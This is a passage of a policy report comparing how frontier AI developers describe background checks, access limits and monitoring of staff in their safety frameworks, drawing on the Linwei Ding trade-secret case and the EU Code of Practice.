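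The GovAI staff member considers the new level especially valuable now that more people recognise insider threats to AI companies. It improves on SL2 because Google DeepMind now recommends some protection against insiders for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. But the staff member overstates the change by saying that Google DeepMind has committed to a higher security standard, since the company's own wording is "define and recommend".

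### An extra measure or an existing one?

In the other, firmer passage, Google DeepMind discusses "insider misuse" of models that reach the thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. It concludes that the risks are "effectively addressed by our baseline controls (such as background checks and access restrictions)" and that nothing more is required at this stage.

The two passages seem to conflict at first. If background checks are part of the baseline, it is odd to list them as an addition to it. And if existing controls are enough to deal with insiders, it is unclear why Google DeepMind recommends a new level to protect against them.

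The first conflict probably comes from using "baseline" in two senses. Security Level 2+ starts from RAND's SL2, which does not include background checks, and adds them. The "baseline controls" are Google's own, and Google may have been running background checks for years. On this reading, both passages are true, but the new level only required background checks that Google was already running.

Another possibility is that Google runs an ordinary check on everyone and a deeper one on people with sensitive access, though Google DeepMind uses the same two words in both passages and never mentions a deeper check. Two levels of checks would make the passages fit together and resemble RAND's advice for SL3.

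The second conflict largely disappears if "insider misuse" means something other than theft. The passage comes at the end of Google DeepMind's rules for releasing models to the public. Elsewhere in version 3.1, Google DeepMind requires safeguards against such misuse only for models it releases externally, so the passage seems to explain why it doesn't require similar safeguards for models its own staff use. On this reading, the passage is about an engineer who asks an internal model to help her design a pathogen, while Security Level 2+ is about an engineer who steals a copy of the model.

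The distinction is sensible, because an engineer who uses the model on Google's servers leaves logs and can lose her access. But it relies heavily on background checks, which can find a criminal record but are a poor guide to what someone will ask a model two years later. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind also suggested "automated monitoring and logging of large-scale internal deployments" as one protection against inappropriate internal access. In version 3.1, it says further measures against insider misuse are unnecessary and names only background checks and access restrictions as the reason, but it publishes no evidence that these controls are enough.

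Still, "our baseline controls (such as background checks …)" describes present practice. It would be false if Google did not run background checks, whereas "may include, for example" could hardly be false. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains no such statement, and OpenAI uses the broader word "screened". But unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind does not say whom its baseline checks cover, so its statement could still be true if Google checked only some of its employees.

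The statement may also have legal force. According to the GovAI staff member's analysis, Google DeepMind, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, does not appear to have published a separate framework for regulators. If Google relies on the Frontier Safety Framework to comply with California's SB 53, it could be penalized for falsely claiming to run background checks. The list of examples under Security Level 2+ would create much less risk for Google because it requires so little.

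### How Google DeepMind can depart from its levels

According to a footnote in version 3.1, Google DeepMind still adopts only RAND's goals, not the measures RAND lists for each level. Google's Security Level 3 therefore doesn't necessarily include the checks on all employees that RAND lists, and readers can't determine Google's rules for staff from RAND's report.

Google DeepMind also allows itself to accept a lower level of security than it recommends. Once a model reaches one of the thresholds in the table, its security must either meet the recommended level or be "adequate" in Google DeepMind's judgement. It might be adequate, for example, if existing measures "match or exceed the level of security applied to other models with similar capabilities". The same wording appears in version 3.0. Google DeepMind can also decide that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks,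 in which case they would no longer need protection from theft.

The comparison with other models could set a low standard. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that no frontier developer can currently stop its most privileged insiders. If that is right, Google could match the security of every comparable model and still be unable to stop an engineer with full access. Google would also find the comparison hard to make well, because its competitors publish little about their staff controls.

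Google DeepMind argues for looking at other developers because strong security at one company does little for society if thieves can get an equally dangerous model elsewhere. This argument is good when the thief is a government or criminal group that can choose its target, but weaker when the thief is an employee acting alone, who can steal only from companies where she has access.

Google DeepMind decides for itself whether its security is adequate. It says that Google's security infrastructure undergoes penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, but does not mention tests in which an employee helps the attacker. The GovAI staff member criticises the framework more generally for relying on internal judgement and involving outside parties only "as needed".

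### Linwei Ding

The criminal case against Linwei Ding provides unusually detailed evidence about how Google monitored its staff before it had a safety framework. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where it trains AI models, so he had authorised access to confidential documents about them.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued periodically until 2 May 2023. He copied material into the notes app on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded more than 1,000 of them. They included details of Google's custom AI chips, its systems of linked graphics processors, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The trade secrets in the indictment do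 not include model weights.

While he was doing this, a start-up in Beijing offered Ding a job as chief technology officer. He later founded his own company in China and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. He did not tell Google about either company.

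Google first noticed Ding's activity in December 2023, when he uploaded more files from China. According to The Wire China, which reported on the trial, Google's security staff spotted 66 files, some containing information about employees, and suspected that he might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues. On 8 December an investigator questioned him by video call. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. The investigator closed the case without discovering the earlier uploads.

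Three weeks later, someone outside Google told the company that Ding had presented his start-up to investors in Beijing. Google suspended his access, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Google found them because of the tip, not its own monitoring, a little over 19 months after the first upload. Ding had already resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024. The FBI searched his home the day before the flight.

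In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August but upheld the others, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit China's government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria as saying the evidence merely suggested that Ding "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

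On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

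### Why Google's monitoring missed him

Once Google's investigators looked at Ding's history, they could see what he had uploaded and when, but the theft was hard to recognise among so much other activity. Google's security staff testified that one system recorded about 3 trillion data points a day on employees' activity, and that another recorded six million uploads and downloads, The Wire China reports. Ding had also pasted material into notes, which removed the author identifiers and folder names that Google's software used to flag sensitive documents.

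That explains the missed uploads better than it explains the interview, because by 8 December the investigator had a specific suspect and the volume of data mattered much less. Searching Ding's past uploads then would have revealed the theft, as it did three weeks later. The kind of insider-risk team Google DeepMind lists under Security Level 2+ would help only if it ran such a search when someone came under suspicion.

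Another control apparently failed. The U.S. Department of Justice describes an "Impossible Location Signal" that would alert Google's security team if an employee's account connected from one place while their badge opened a door in another. On three days in December 2023, while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at his office in California. The Wire China reports that Google did not flag the mismatch. If Google had published a description of this alarm as a personnel security claim, it would have been precise and reassuring without revealing that the alarm could fail.

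The case is weaker evidence about weights. A set of PDFs is small compared with a large model, and Google may have guarded its weights much more closely than its chip documents. All of this happened before version 1.0 of Google's framework, so it does not show that Google broke the framework or that its monitoring is still as weak. On the other hand, Ding was not an especially careful thief. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge, in a ruling, called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

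It is also unclear whether Google ran a background check on Ding. The indictment describes guards, badges, logs, access limits, confidentiality agreements and security training, but doesn't mention background checks. Prosecutors had reason to list Google's protections, because US law treats information as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. But they presented the list as examples, so the absence of background checks from it doesn't prove much.

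A check at hiring would probably not have helped, because Ding had worked for two established American chip-design companies, and the messages shown at his trial date his contact with a recruiter in China to August 2020, more than a year after he joined Google. A later check on his outside business interests could have found more, especially after he incorporated his company in Shanghai in October 2023. Google DeepMind does not say in version 3.1 that it repeats its background checks.

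## What do the other developers say?

Among Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, only Amazon names background checks in its safety framework. The other three mention insiders as a threat but describe limits on access to model weights instead of checks on people. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Meta and xAI were among the companies that published fuller frameworks as US and EU compliance deadlines approached. Neither added a commitment to screen staff.

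| Developer | Date | Screening | Access to weights | Monitoring of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | February 2025 | "Employment at Amazon requires background checks" | Staff must belong to a permission group and log in with a hardware token | Access to sensitive resources "is monitored for unusual access patterns" |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | Nothing | For high-risk models, limited to core research, safety and security teams | "Enhanced logging" on workstations, as a likely measure for critical-risk models |
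| Meta | April 2026 | Nothing | "Heightened access controls" for high-risk and critical-risk models | Nothing |
| xAI | June 2026 | Only an undefined mention of "personnel safeguards" | "Role-based access controls" | "Real-time monitoring to prevent unauthorized transfer" |

### Amazon checks everyone it employs

Amazon issued its Frontier Model Safety Framework for the Paris AI summit of February 2025 and was still testing new models under it in January 2026, when Krishna, Memelli and colleagues published *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*. In an appendix on security, Amazon writes, "Employment at Amazon requires background checks (to the extent possible under local law)."

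Amazon's statement is clearer than anything in Anthropic's, OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's framework. Amazon specifies the check and makes it a condition of employment for every employee, including warehouse workers as well as engineers who train models. OpenAI's statement that people "are screened" also covers contractors, which Amazon's does not. Amazon's statement matches RAND's SL3 advice to check all employees, but not its advice to do extra screening every six months for people with access to weights.

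The exception for local law is reasonable, but some countries restrict what an employer may find out about a criminal record, so two engineers with the same access could have passed quite different checks.

Amazon probably runs the check only once. Its next sentence begins with "Thereafter" and describes monitoring employees' access to sensitive resources, with a security team following up anything suspicious. Amazon's examples of those resources are code repositories, wiki pages and design documents. Model weights aren't among the examples, though it would be odd if the monitoring didn't cover them.

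Elsewhere in the framework, Amazon does tie access controls to its models. Engineers and data scientists must belong to the correct "Critical Permission Groups" to reach "any model systems or data". Amazon says it audits these groups regularly and updates permissions automatically when people's duties change. An engineer who moved to a sales job should therefore lose her access straight away, whereas she might keep it for months at a company that only reviewed permissions every six months, as the EU's Code of Practice allows.

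The appendix is also relevant to Oliver Habryka's argument that staff at Anthropic's cloud providers could steal its weights. Amazon allows only "screened personnel" with specific approvals into its data centres and keeps the access records for at least ten years. The people who build and run the buildings have no access to the software inside. These controls would hinder a technician acting alone more than the senior executive in Habryka's scenario, who could get someone to alter the logs.

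### What a company-wide programme leaves out

Cloud companies had good reasons to vet their staff long before model weights were worth stealing, because banks, hospitals and governments store data with them and want to know who could read it. A cloud company's brief reference to its existing controls may therefore reflect a large and well-tested programme. But even if that programme is excellent, outsiders may learn little from it about access to weights.

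Suppose the engineer who adapts models works at Amazon. She passed a background check when she joined, logs in with a hardware token and belongs to the right permission group. Even if all these controls worked perfectly, she could still copy the weights, because her job puts her in that group. Amazon doesn't say how many people are in the group or whether joining it requires a further check. It has "two-person rules for more sensitive operations", but doesn't say whether copying weights is one of them.

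Amazon describes its current controls as a baseline for stronger measures it is designing for more dangerous models. It names no stronger measure for screening or approving staff, although it says its insider threat team is among those working on ways to track attackers who target AI models. In its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Amazon refers readers to the same appendix.

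Microsoft relies more on outside standards. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2026, it draws on NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls, and says its products have certifications including ISO 27001 and SOC 2. Both SP 800-53 and ISO 27001 contain controls on screening staff, so Microsoft probably runs some checks.

However, a certificate applies only to the systems the auditor examined. Microsoft refers to certified "products", and a model still in training is not yet a product. The framework doesn't say whether the machines that hold the model's weights are covered. Even if they are, an auditor could confirm that Microsoft checks new employees without finding out how many of them can read the weights.

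### Microsoft names teams, and Meta no longer does

Microsoft's main statement about insiders applies to models that it rates as high-risk before adding safeguards. It says these will have "security measures protective against most cybercrime groups and insider threats". It isn't clear whether "most" applies to insiders too. If it does, Microsoft, like Anthropic, excludes some insiders, but it doesn't say which.

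The sentence closely resembles RAND's description of SL3, and Microsoft says it uses RAND's levels as a benchmark for protecting unreleased weights. But Microsoft's examples of requirements leave out RAND's background checks and list only restricted access, several layers of defence, and tests in which specialists try to steal the weights.

As an example of restricted access, Microsoft says that only its core research, safety and security teams can access the weights of its most capable models. This claim is fairly precise, since an access log showing that a marketing analyst had opened those weights would be evidence against it. But Microsoft does not say how large these teams can be, and an engineer who adapts models is presumably in one of them.

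Microsoft writes that its planned requirements for critical-risk models "will likely include" tamper-resistant workstations with extra logging. Google DeepMind had a very similar measure in its 2024 framework but dropped it the following year. Microsoft also expects to put physical limits on how much data can leave the networks that hold weights. A slow physical connection could restrain even an administrator who can switch off a software quota.

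Microsoft left the passage on insiders nearly word for word the same between the first version of its framework, from February 2025, and the 2026 version. It made the revision after the EU had finalised its Code and California and New York had passed their laws. The revision added new risks and changed how often Microsoft reviews the framework. As a signatory of the Code, Microsoft may have told the EU's AI Office more about screening than it tells the public.

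Meta's wording changed much more. In its first framework, from February 2025, Meta promised that only "a small number of experts" would have access to a critical-risk model and only "a core research team" to a high-risk model, as METR records. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced it on 7 April 2026, says Meta will "initiate protocols for heightened access controls" in both cases.

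The old wording limited how many people could have access, though "small" was vague. A log showing that 400 people could open a critical-risk model would have been strong evidence that Meta had broken its promise. Under the new wording, Meta could give 400 people access as long as it had previously given access to more, or had introduced stricter login checks for each of them.

Meta probably dropped its promise to restrict critical-risk models to a handful of experts because of a larger policy change. In 2025, it said it would stop developing such a model if it couldn't reduce the risk. It now allows development to continue if safeguards reduce the risk enough. Meta says that "strictly scoping down access to model weights" is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because more people need to work with the model. Its change log records that development may now continue,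 but not that the access limits were removed.

Meta also made two additions that concern insiders. First, it says it maintains baseline controls to protect weights against "internal and external threat actors". These controls apply to the frontier models it releases under the framework, whatever their risk level, and the wording resembles "internal or external parties" in California's SB 53. Second, Meta promises that its reports on new models will include an overview of how it protects weights from internal threats. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced one such report, for its Muse Spark model, together with the new framework. An overview could describe screening, but Meta has not promised this.

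Meta sometimes publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, so theft of those weights matters only before release. An insider could also do harm before release by tampering with the weights. Meta's baseline is supposed to prevent both theft and tampering.

### xAI names insiders but promises less

Elon Musk's xAI had become SpaceXAI by July 2026, when Axios published *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information*. The company's current framework, which took effect on 30 June, still uses the name xAI.

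xAI's 2025 frameworks never mentioned insiders in their passages on information security, but they claimed that the company's security was "sufficient to prevent" the theft of critical model information by "a motivated non-state actor". When xAI (2025) rewrote the framework on 30 December to comply with SB 53, it kept this claim and added three practices: encrypting the weights, limiting access by role, and monitoring in real time to prevent unauthorised transfers.

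Read literally, xAI's claim was that its security would stop an engineer from stealing weights for money, since such an engineer is a motivated non-state actor. Anthropic did not claim this much even for its ASL-3 standard. A single successful theft by an employee would have disproved xAI's claim.

In June 2026, xAI (2026) removed the claim. It now promises to maintain a "Security Goal" of the kind the EU's Code requires, covering "insider threats" and state-sponsored groups, among others. The new text shows more clearly which attackers xAI has considered. But xAI could keep the promise by writing and reviewing the document, even if an engineer then stole the weights.

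xAI signed the Code's security chapter, but its framework doesn't mention background checks. The closest reference is to "personnel safeguards", in a sentence about protecting personal data and users' content. These could be background checks, confidentiality agreements or training, and xAI doesn't connect them to weights.

xAI gives a better hint when it says its security standards are "based on" revision 3 of NIST SP 800-171, which the US government wrote for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information. That standard calls for screening people before they get access to a system and rescreening them under specified conditions. If xAI follows it in full on the systems that hold weights, it screens the people who use those systems. But xAI may have left parts of the standard out, and it doesn't say which systems the standard covers. It also cites SOC 2 Type II evaluations,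 in which an auditor tests whether controls worked over a period of months, but it doesn't say whether those evaluations covered weights.

In 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, accusing the engineer of taking confidential files. The suit casts some doubt on the claims in xAI's frameworks but doesn't refute them, because an accusation is not proof and confidential files need not include model weights. xAI presumably had some record of what the engineer did, since it brought the case. That would be evidence that it can investigate a suspected theft afterwards, but its framework describes monitoring "to prevent" transfers, which is harder. If a court found that the engineer had taken weights, xAI's claim that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor would look false.

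The suit also shows that xAI had a concrete reason to think about insiders before it rewrote its framework in December 2025, but that version still didn't name them as a threat. xAI added them six months later in a passage that borrows from the EU's Code, so European rules are a more likely reason for the change than the lawsuit.

### NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver

METR's December 2025 survey quotes what four more developers say about protecting weights. None of the quoted passages mentions background checks.

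Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, is the most informative of the four. It lists insider threats among the risks its controls address. The controls include "just-in-time access", which gives employees permission when they need it instead of permanently. Cohere adds that "internal access to unreleased model weights is even more strenuously restricted". It is one of the few developers to say it treats weights more strictly than other sensitive material, but it doesn't explain how.

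The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also develops models, writes that it "will initially restrict access to model weights to essential personnel" when a model shows frontier capabilities. It doesn't define "essential", and "initially" allows it to widen the group later.

G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, defines its security levels by who should be unable to steal the weights. From the second level up, theft by "a malicious individual or organization" should be highly unlikely. That description could include an employee, but G42's examples are state-sponsored attackers, organised criminals and terrorists.

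Magic plans controls, based on RAND's report, that would limit "unauthorized access" to its training environments, code and weights. An engineer whose job includes using the weights already has authorised access, so the plan as worded wouldn't restrict her much.

METR found no measures for securing weights in the framework of Naver, a South Korean internet company. The framework does cover misuse of models and loss of control over them, both of which can result from theft of the weights.

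### The Chinese developers and the Frontier Model Forum

No Chinese company is among the twelve developers whose frameworks METR counted in December 2025, and DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed the EU's Code. Most Western developers use frameworks of this kind to describe how they protect weights. Chinese companies may have made statements about their staff elsewhere.

The Frontier Model Forum sets no expectations about insiders in its report on risk taxonomy and thresholds, because it leaves safeguards to separate technical reports. When the report was published, the Forum's members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and all six had frameworks. The report covers how members decide which risks are severe enough to include.

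Some developers refer to the Forum in their frameworks. Microsoft says it will apply the Forum's best practices where relevant and appropriate. Amazon plans to use industry bodies such as the Forum to share "threat patterns and indicators" with other developers. Sharing these could help a company recognise a method of theft that an employee had used elsewhere. In December 2025, xAI also cited the Forum's best practices, giving protocols for testing models as an example, but it removed the reference in June 2026. None of these references commits a company to a particular check on its staff.

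## How specific are the statements, and have they become more so?

Amazon, Google DeepMind and OpenAI say publicly that they screen staff, but none says how often it repeats the checks. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI do not clearly claim to screen anyone. More frameworks mention insiders now than in early 2025, mostly in sentences that describe current practice or give examples.

The table applies the six questions about specificity to each company's current text. "Insiders left out" covers any insider the company does not claim to stop or check.

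| Developer and date | Who is screened | What the check covers | How often | What depends on it | Insiders left out | Firmness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, February 2025 | All employees | "Background checks" | Not stated | Employment | Contractors not mentioned | Rule in force: "requires" |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | "Personnel with sensitive access" | Background and identity | Not stated | Not stated | None named | Example: "may include"; practice: "our baseline controls" |
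| OpenAI, May 2026 | Employees and contractors | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None named | Practice: "are screened" |
| xAI, June 2026 | Not stated | Undefined "personnel safeguards" | Not stated | Not stated | None named | Describes access controls |
| Anthropic, July and August 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Those with weight access | Describes access controls |
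| Microsoft, February 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Possibly some | Commits to access limits for high-risk models |
| Meta, April 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None named | Commits to "heightened" access controls |

The Anthropic row covers the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and Risk Reports, but not the Frontier Compliance Framework, which also describes how Anthropic protects weights.

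The companies that screen staff are clearest about whom they screen and least clear about how often. The EU's Code of Practice likewise specifies whose background a developer should check but not what a check includes or when to repeat it, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind left the same points open. Amazon published its framework five months before the Code, so it can't have been following the Code and probably wrote down a rule that already applied to its whole workforce.

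xAI comes closest to saying when it repeats checks, but only through the US government standard it cites, which calls for rescreening.

All seven companies say more about access than about people. Anthropic is the extreme case. It has published the most detailed account of how an engineer gets permission to use the weights, but its row is empty on screening. Anthropic (2026) says on its Transparency Hub page about voluntary commitments that two-party controls protect its models, "with explicit per-user access validation". Such validation can confirm that an engineer has permission, but it can't establish whether granting that permission was wise.

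The table compares what companies have published, not what they do, so a company with an empty row may screen its engineers more thoroughly than Amazon does.

### Do companies mention staff more often?

The statements have become more specific if the comparison starts in early 2025. Amazon seems to have been the only one of the seven developers whose framework mentioned background checks in summer 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind added mentions to theirs in spring 2026. Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all published new passages on insiders between 7 April and 30 June 2026.

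Regulation is the most likely cause of these changes, since four companies are unlikely to have independently reconsidered the risk from insiders within twelve weeks. The European Commission was due to gain enforcement powers over these models on 2 August, and California's law had been in force since January. Meta, however, has not signed the Code, and its new wording is closer to that of California's law.

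The increase in specificity looks smaller when statements from 2023 and 2024 are included. Google DeepMind published fairly precise limits on staff access in 2024 and dropped them in February 2025, so its 2026 text partly makes up for that removal. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its insider threat programmes would require multi-party controls, and the White House commitments of the same year already included insider threat detection.

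Anthropic has also made insiders slightly less prominent on its voluntary commitments page. An archived version, which Anthropic keeps online, has a section called "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards". By July 2026 the corresponding section was called "Cybersecurity Safeguards", and no heading mentioned insiders. This may just be tidying, since the page still mentions two-party controls.

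A company that discusses the subject may still do so briefly. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report is more than 100 pages long, but its appendix on weight security is about two pages.

### How much of the wording comes from the Code?

OpenAI took its headings and some of its measures from the Code. A comparison sheet by the Future of Life Institute shows that the Code sorts its security measures into five groups: general measures, protecting unreleased weights, hardening the interfaces that give access to them, insider threats, and testing whether the defences work. The four rows of the table in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework have the same names as the last four groups, in the same order. This is unsurprising because the framework is also OpenAI's public summary under the Code.

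The next table sets the Code's four insider measures beside the closest words from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Measure in the Code | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks on employees and contractors with actual or likely weight access | "Personnel (employees and contractors) are screened" | "background checks and ID verification for personnel with sensitive access" |
| Training on insider threats | "subject to regular training" | Nothing |
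| Sandboxes that make it harder for a model to send out its weights | "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default" | Sandboxes for "the processing of untrusted inputs" |
| Checks for tampering with training data | Nothing | "review of model training data for signs of tampering" |
| No equivalent among the four | "Internal monitoring for anomalous activity" | Insider-risk teams, simulated attacks, searches for intruders |

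Each company has a version of three of the four measures, and each leaves out a different one. Neither uses the most precise part of the Code's background-check measure, the phrase about people who "might reasonably obtain" access.

The sandboxes also differ in what they confine. The Code's and OpenAI's confine the model, while Google DeepMind's example confines material that arrives from outside, such as a file that might contain malicious code. That protects against an attacker who tricks the system, but it does less to stop a model from copying itself out.

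Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework contains the phrase "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters", which matches one of the Code's headings word for word, though the framework never cites the Code. Google DeepMind probably borrowed the phrase, since Google has signed the Code and the framework otherwise nearly always uses "model weights".

Not all seven companies have converged. xAI adopted the Code's term "Security Goal" but not its background checks. Microsoft and Amazon wrote their passages on staff before the Code existed and have barely changed them since. Anthropic has signed the Code, but its Responsible Scaling Policy does not reproduce the list of insider measures.

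Shared wording makes the companies' statements easier to compare, but it does not make them more specific than the Code. Once a regulator has accepted its wording, a company has little reason to add an interval or a definition that nobody required.

### Have descriptions replaced commitments?

Anthropic's statements have clearly become less binding. In 2023 it wrote "We commit to the following security themes". Its strongest words about insiders are now recommendations to the whole industry, and it describes its own controls in reports that allow it to change them if it discloses the change. Meta's statements have changed more in substance than in form. Meta still says what it will do, but it no longer says it will limit access to a small group.

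The other companies don't fit the pattern well. OpenAI kept its 2025 statement that it "will require" certain access controls and added a description of screening in a second document. xAI used to describe its security as sufficient and now promises to maintain a goal, which is a weaker claim worded more like a commitment. Microsoft's and Amazon's statements have hardly changed.

The pattern is stronger for screening alone. None of the seven companies writes that it *will* screen the people who have access to its weights. Amazon says it "requires" background checks, OpenAI says its staff "are screened", and Google DeepMind mentions checks as an example and as an existing control.

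Part of the explanation is that the new rules call for descriptions. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers, based mainly on the Code and partly on California's SB 53. It quotes the Code's requirement that a framework contain "a high-level description of implemented and planned processes and measures". SB 53 similarly requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic. A company lawyer who supplies only what these rules require will produce a description. The rules also allow firmer language, though, and METR's template opens with the statement that the framework "outlines our commitments".

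A description can also bind a company more tightly than a promise, depending on where it appears. In the framework OpenAI publishes under SB 53, "are screened" may carry more legal weight than "we will" would in a voluntary policy. When Anthropic published its own compliance framework, it argued that the law ensures commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". That is a good argument for statements in the documents the law covers, but it does not extend to optional examples introduced by "may include", which a company can ignore without abandoning a commitment.

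### More detail without a bigger promise

Google DeepMind's latest revision gained detail by naming six measures that Security Level 2+ might include, but all six are optional.

Anthropic's May 2025 revision became more precise by defining two kinds of insider in a footnote, and no other developer states as clearly which employees it does not expect its defences to stop. But the same footnote removed everyone with access to the weights from the standard.

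Scoring frameworks by the number of details they contain would give both companies credit, although one took on no obligation to adopt any particular measure and the other narrowed what it promised. It would also undervalue a short but strong commitment. For example, a pledge that "everyone who can copy the weights will pass a background check every year" would contain only one measure, but it would commit a company to more on screening than anything the seven have published.

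### What do outside raters look for?

METR's comparison of twelve frameworks uses nine elements:

- capability thresholds
- security for model weights
- safeguards on released models
- conditions for halting deployment
- conditions for halting development
- testing that draws out a model's full abilities
- the timing of tests
- accountability
- updates to the policy

METR records whether each element is present in a framework. It notes that security risks "can come from insiders", but gives a framework the same mark for weight security whether it covers screening, access limits or only encryption.

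This matters most for Amazon, which mentions background checks in an appendix. METR's section on weight security quotes Amazon on hardware tokens and permission groups but not on these checks. METR's broad categories suit its purpose of showing what the frameworks have in common, but its table doesn't show which companies screen their staff.

The Future of Life Institute's sheet is closer to the subject because it compares frameworks with the Code. Insider threats are one item in a list under Measure 6.2, which covers security mitigations, and the sheet does not assess them separately. Its comments are mostly about vagueness in general. For example, it finds that Anthropic's ASL-3 measures are "high-level outcomes" without "actionable and measurable protocols", that OpenAI gives "only illustrative examples", and that Google DeepMind does not specify the measures behind its security levels.

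Those criticisms apply to staff controls too, but the Future of Life Institute does not say so. It notes that Anthropic's standard clearly defines which attackers are in and out of scope, but does not mention that employees with weight access were out of scope. The sheet covers eight companies, including three Chinese developers for which the institute found no published framework. It omits Amazon and Microsoft, one of which has the clearest statement on background checks.

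METR and the Future of Life Institute both compared versions from 2025, before OpenAI and Google DeepMind first mentioned screening. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of Google DeepMind's newer text, welcomes the added measures against insiders but criticises the limited external accountability. It assesses the framework as a whole and does not score its personnel measures.

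*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* comes closer to testing staff controls, because it assesses commitments that cover insider threat detection and access to weights, but not background checks.

Developers therefore gain little in these comparisons by describing their screening precisely. A rater could easily change that by splitting weight security into separate entries for access, screening and monitoring, since the relevant sentences are short and public.

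### How much has to stay secret?

Developers have two main arguments for vagueness. The first is that details help attackers. When Anthropic published its planned safeguards in October 2024, it said it was giving a "high-level description" to offer insight "without compromising our defenses against potential threats". If a company revealed that its checks go back seven years and never involve calls to references abroad, a foreign intelligence service could pick a recruit whose only troubling job was eight years ago or in another country.

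The other argument is that details go out of date. Google DeepMind expects the concrete measures behind each of its security levels to "evolve substantially", because AI security is still being actively researched. Anthropic similarly hopes that the industry recommendations in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) "will become increasingly specific over time". A company that commits to specific methods in a public document may keep following them after better ones appear.

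The second argument is convincing for sandboxes and for monitoring AI agents, where the technology changes within months, but much less so for background checks. Governments have screened people with access to secrets for decades, and a company needs no new research to decide whether to repeat a check every year or every five years. If it later changes its mind, it can publish the new interval. Anthropic revised its policy four times between February and July 2026, so updating a policy is evidently not a great burden.

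The argument about attackers is stronger, but it varies across the six questions. Coverage is the easiest to publish because employees already know whether their employer checked their backgrounds, and an outsider planning a theft could learn this from a former employee. Amazon has published its rule for all employees since February 2025.

How often a company repeats its checks is only slightly more sensitive. A foreign intelligence service with a recruit inside the company might find it useful to know that the next check was eleven months away, but the recruit would learn the interval anyway when the company checked her again. The company could also publish the longest interval it allows and still keep some checks unscheduled.

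Companies need to be more careful when disclosing exceptions, because a statement like "We do not check contractors at our Dublin office" could help a thief find a job that gets around vetting. A company could instead publish the share of people with weight access whose check is overdue or was waived, without saying who they are or where they work. Anthropic has already made a broader disclosure, that its security standard does not cover insiders with weight access, so at least one developer considers a general statement about gaps safe enough to publish.

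The content of a check is the hardest detail to disclose, but a company could still publish the broad categories it examines and keep its methods and thresholds for rejection private. The US government, which protects secrets at least as sensitive as model weights, tells applicants for security clearances that it will look at their finances and foreign contacts.

The security measures that developers already disclose also weaken the case for silence about screening. In the same October 2024 description, Anthropic said that it would plant fake model weights to catch intruders and regularly sweep its offices for surveillance devices. Knowing about the fake weights could make a thief more cautious about which file to open, and would be much more useful to her than knowing that everyone with access is rechecked each year.

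Developers can redact details without hiding that they have addressed a topic. Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction in its public Risk Reports and to try to give a brief reason. But the table of contents in its February 2026 report lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers cannot tell what it covers. A developer could redact the full text of an appendix but keep a title such as "Screening of staff with weight access". The public would then know that the developer had addressed the subject, without learning its methods.

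## Which statements could an outsider check?

An outsider could check many of the developers' statements about staff, but hardly any from public documents alone. Checking most of them would require reading personnel files or access logs, or trying to get around a control. None of the outside audits and reviews that developers have announced clearly covers staff screening.

The table gives one real statement for each kind of evidence.

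| Evidence needed | Statement | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Meta says its reports on new models will include an overview of how it protects weights from internal threats | A report without such an overview |
| Records that an auditor could read | Amazon says employment "requires background checks" | The file of an employee who started work without a check that local law allowed |
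| A live test of the control | Anthropic says employees need a second party's approval to get access to the weights | A tester who opens the weights alone |
| None available | Google DeepMind says its baseline controls "effectively" address insider misuse of some dangerous models | Perhaps a serious case of misuse, but the absence of one would not confirm the claim |

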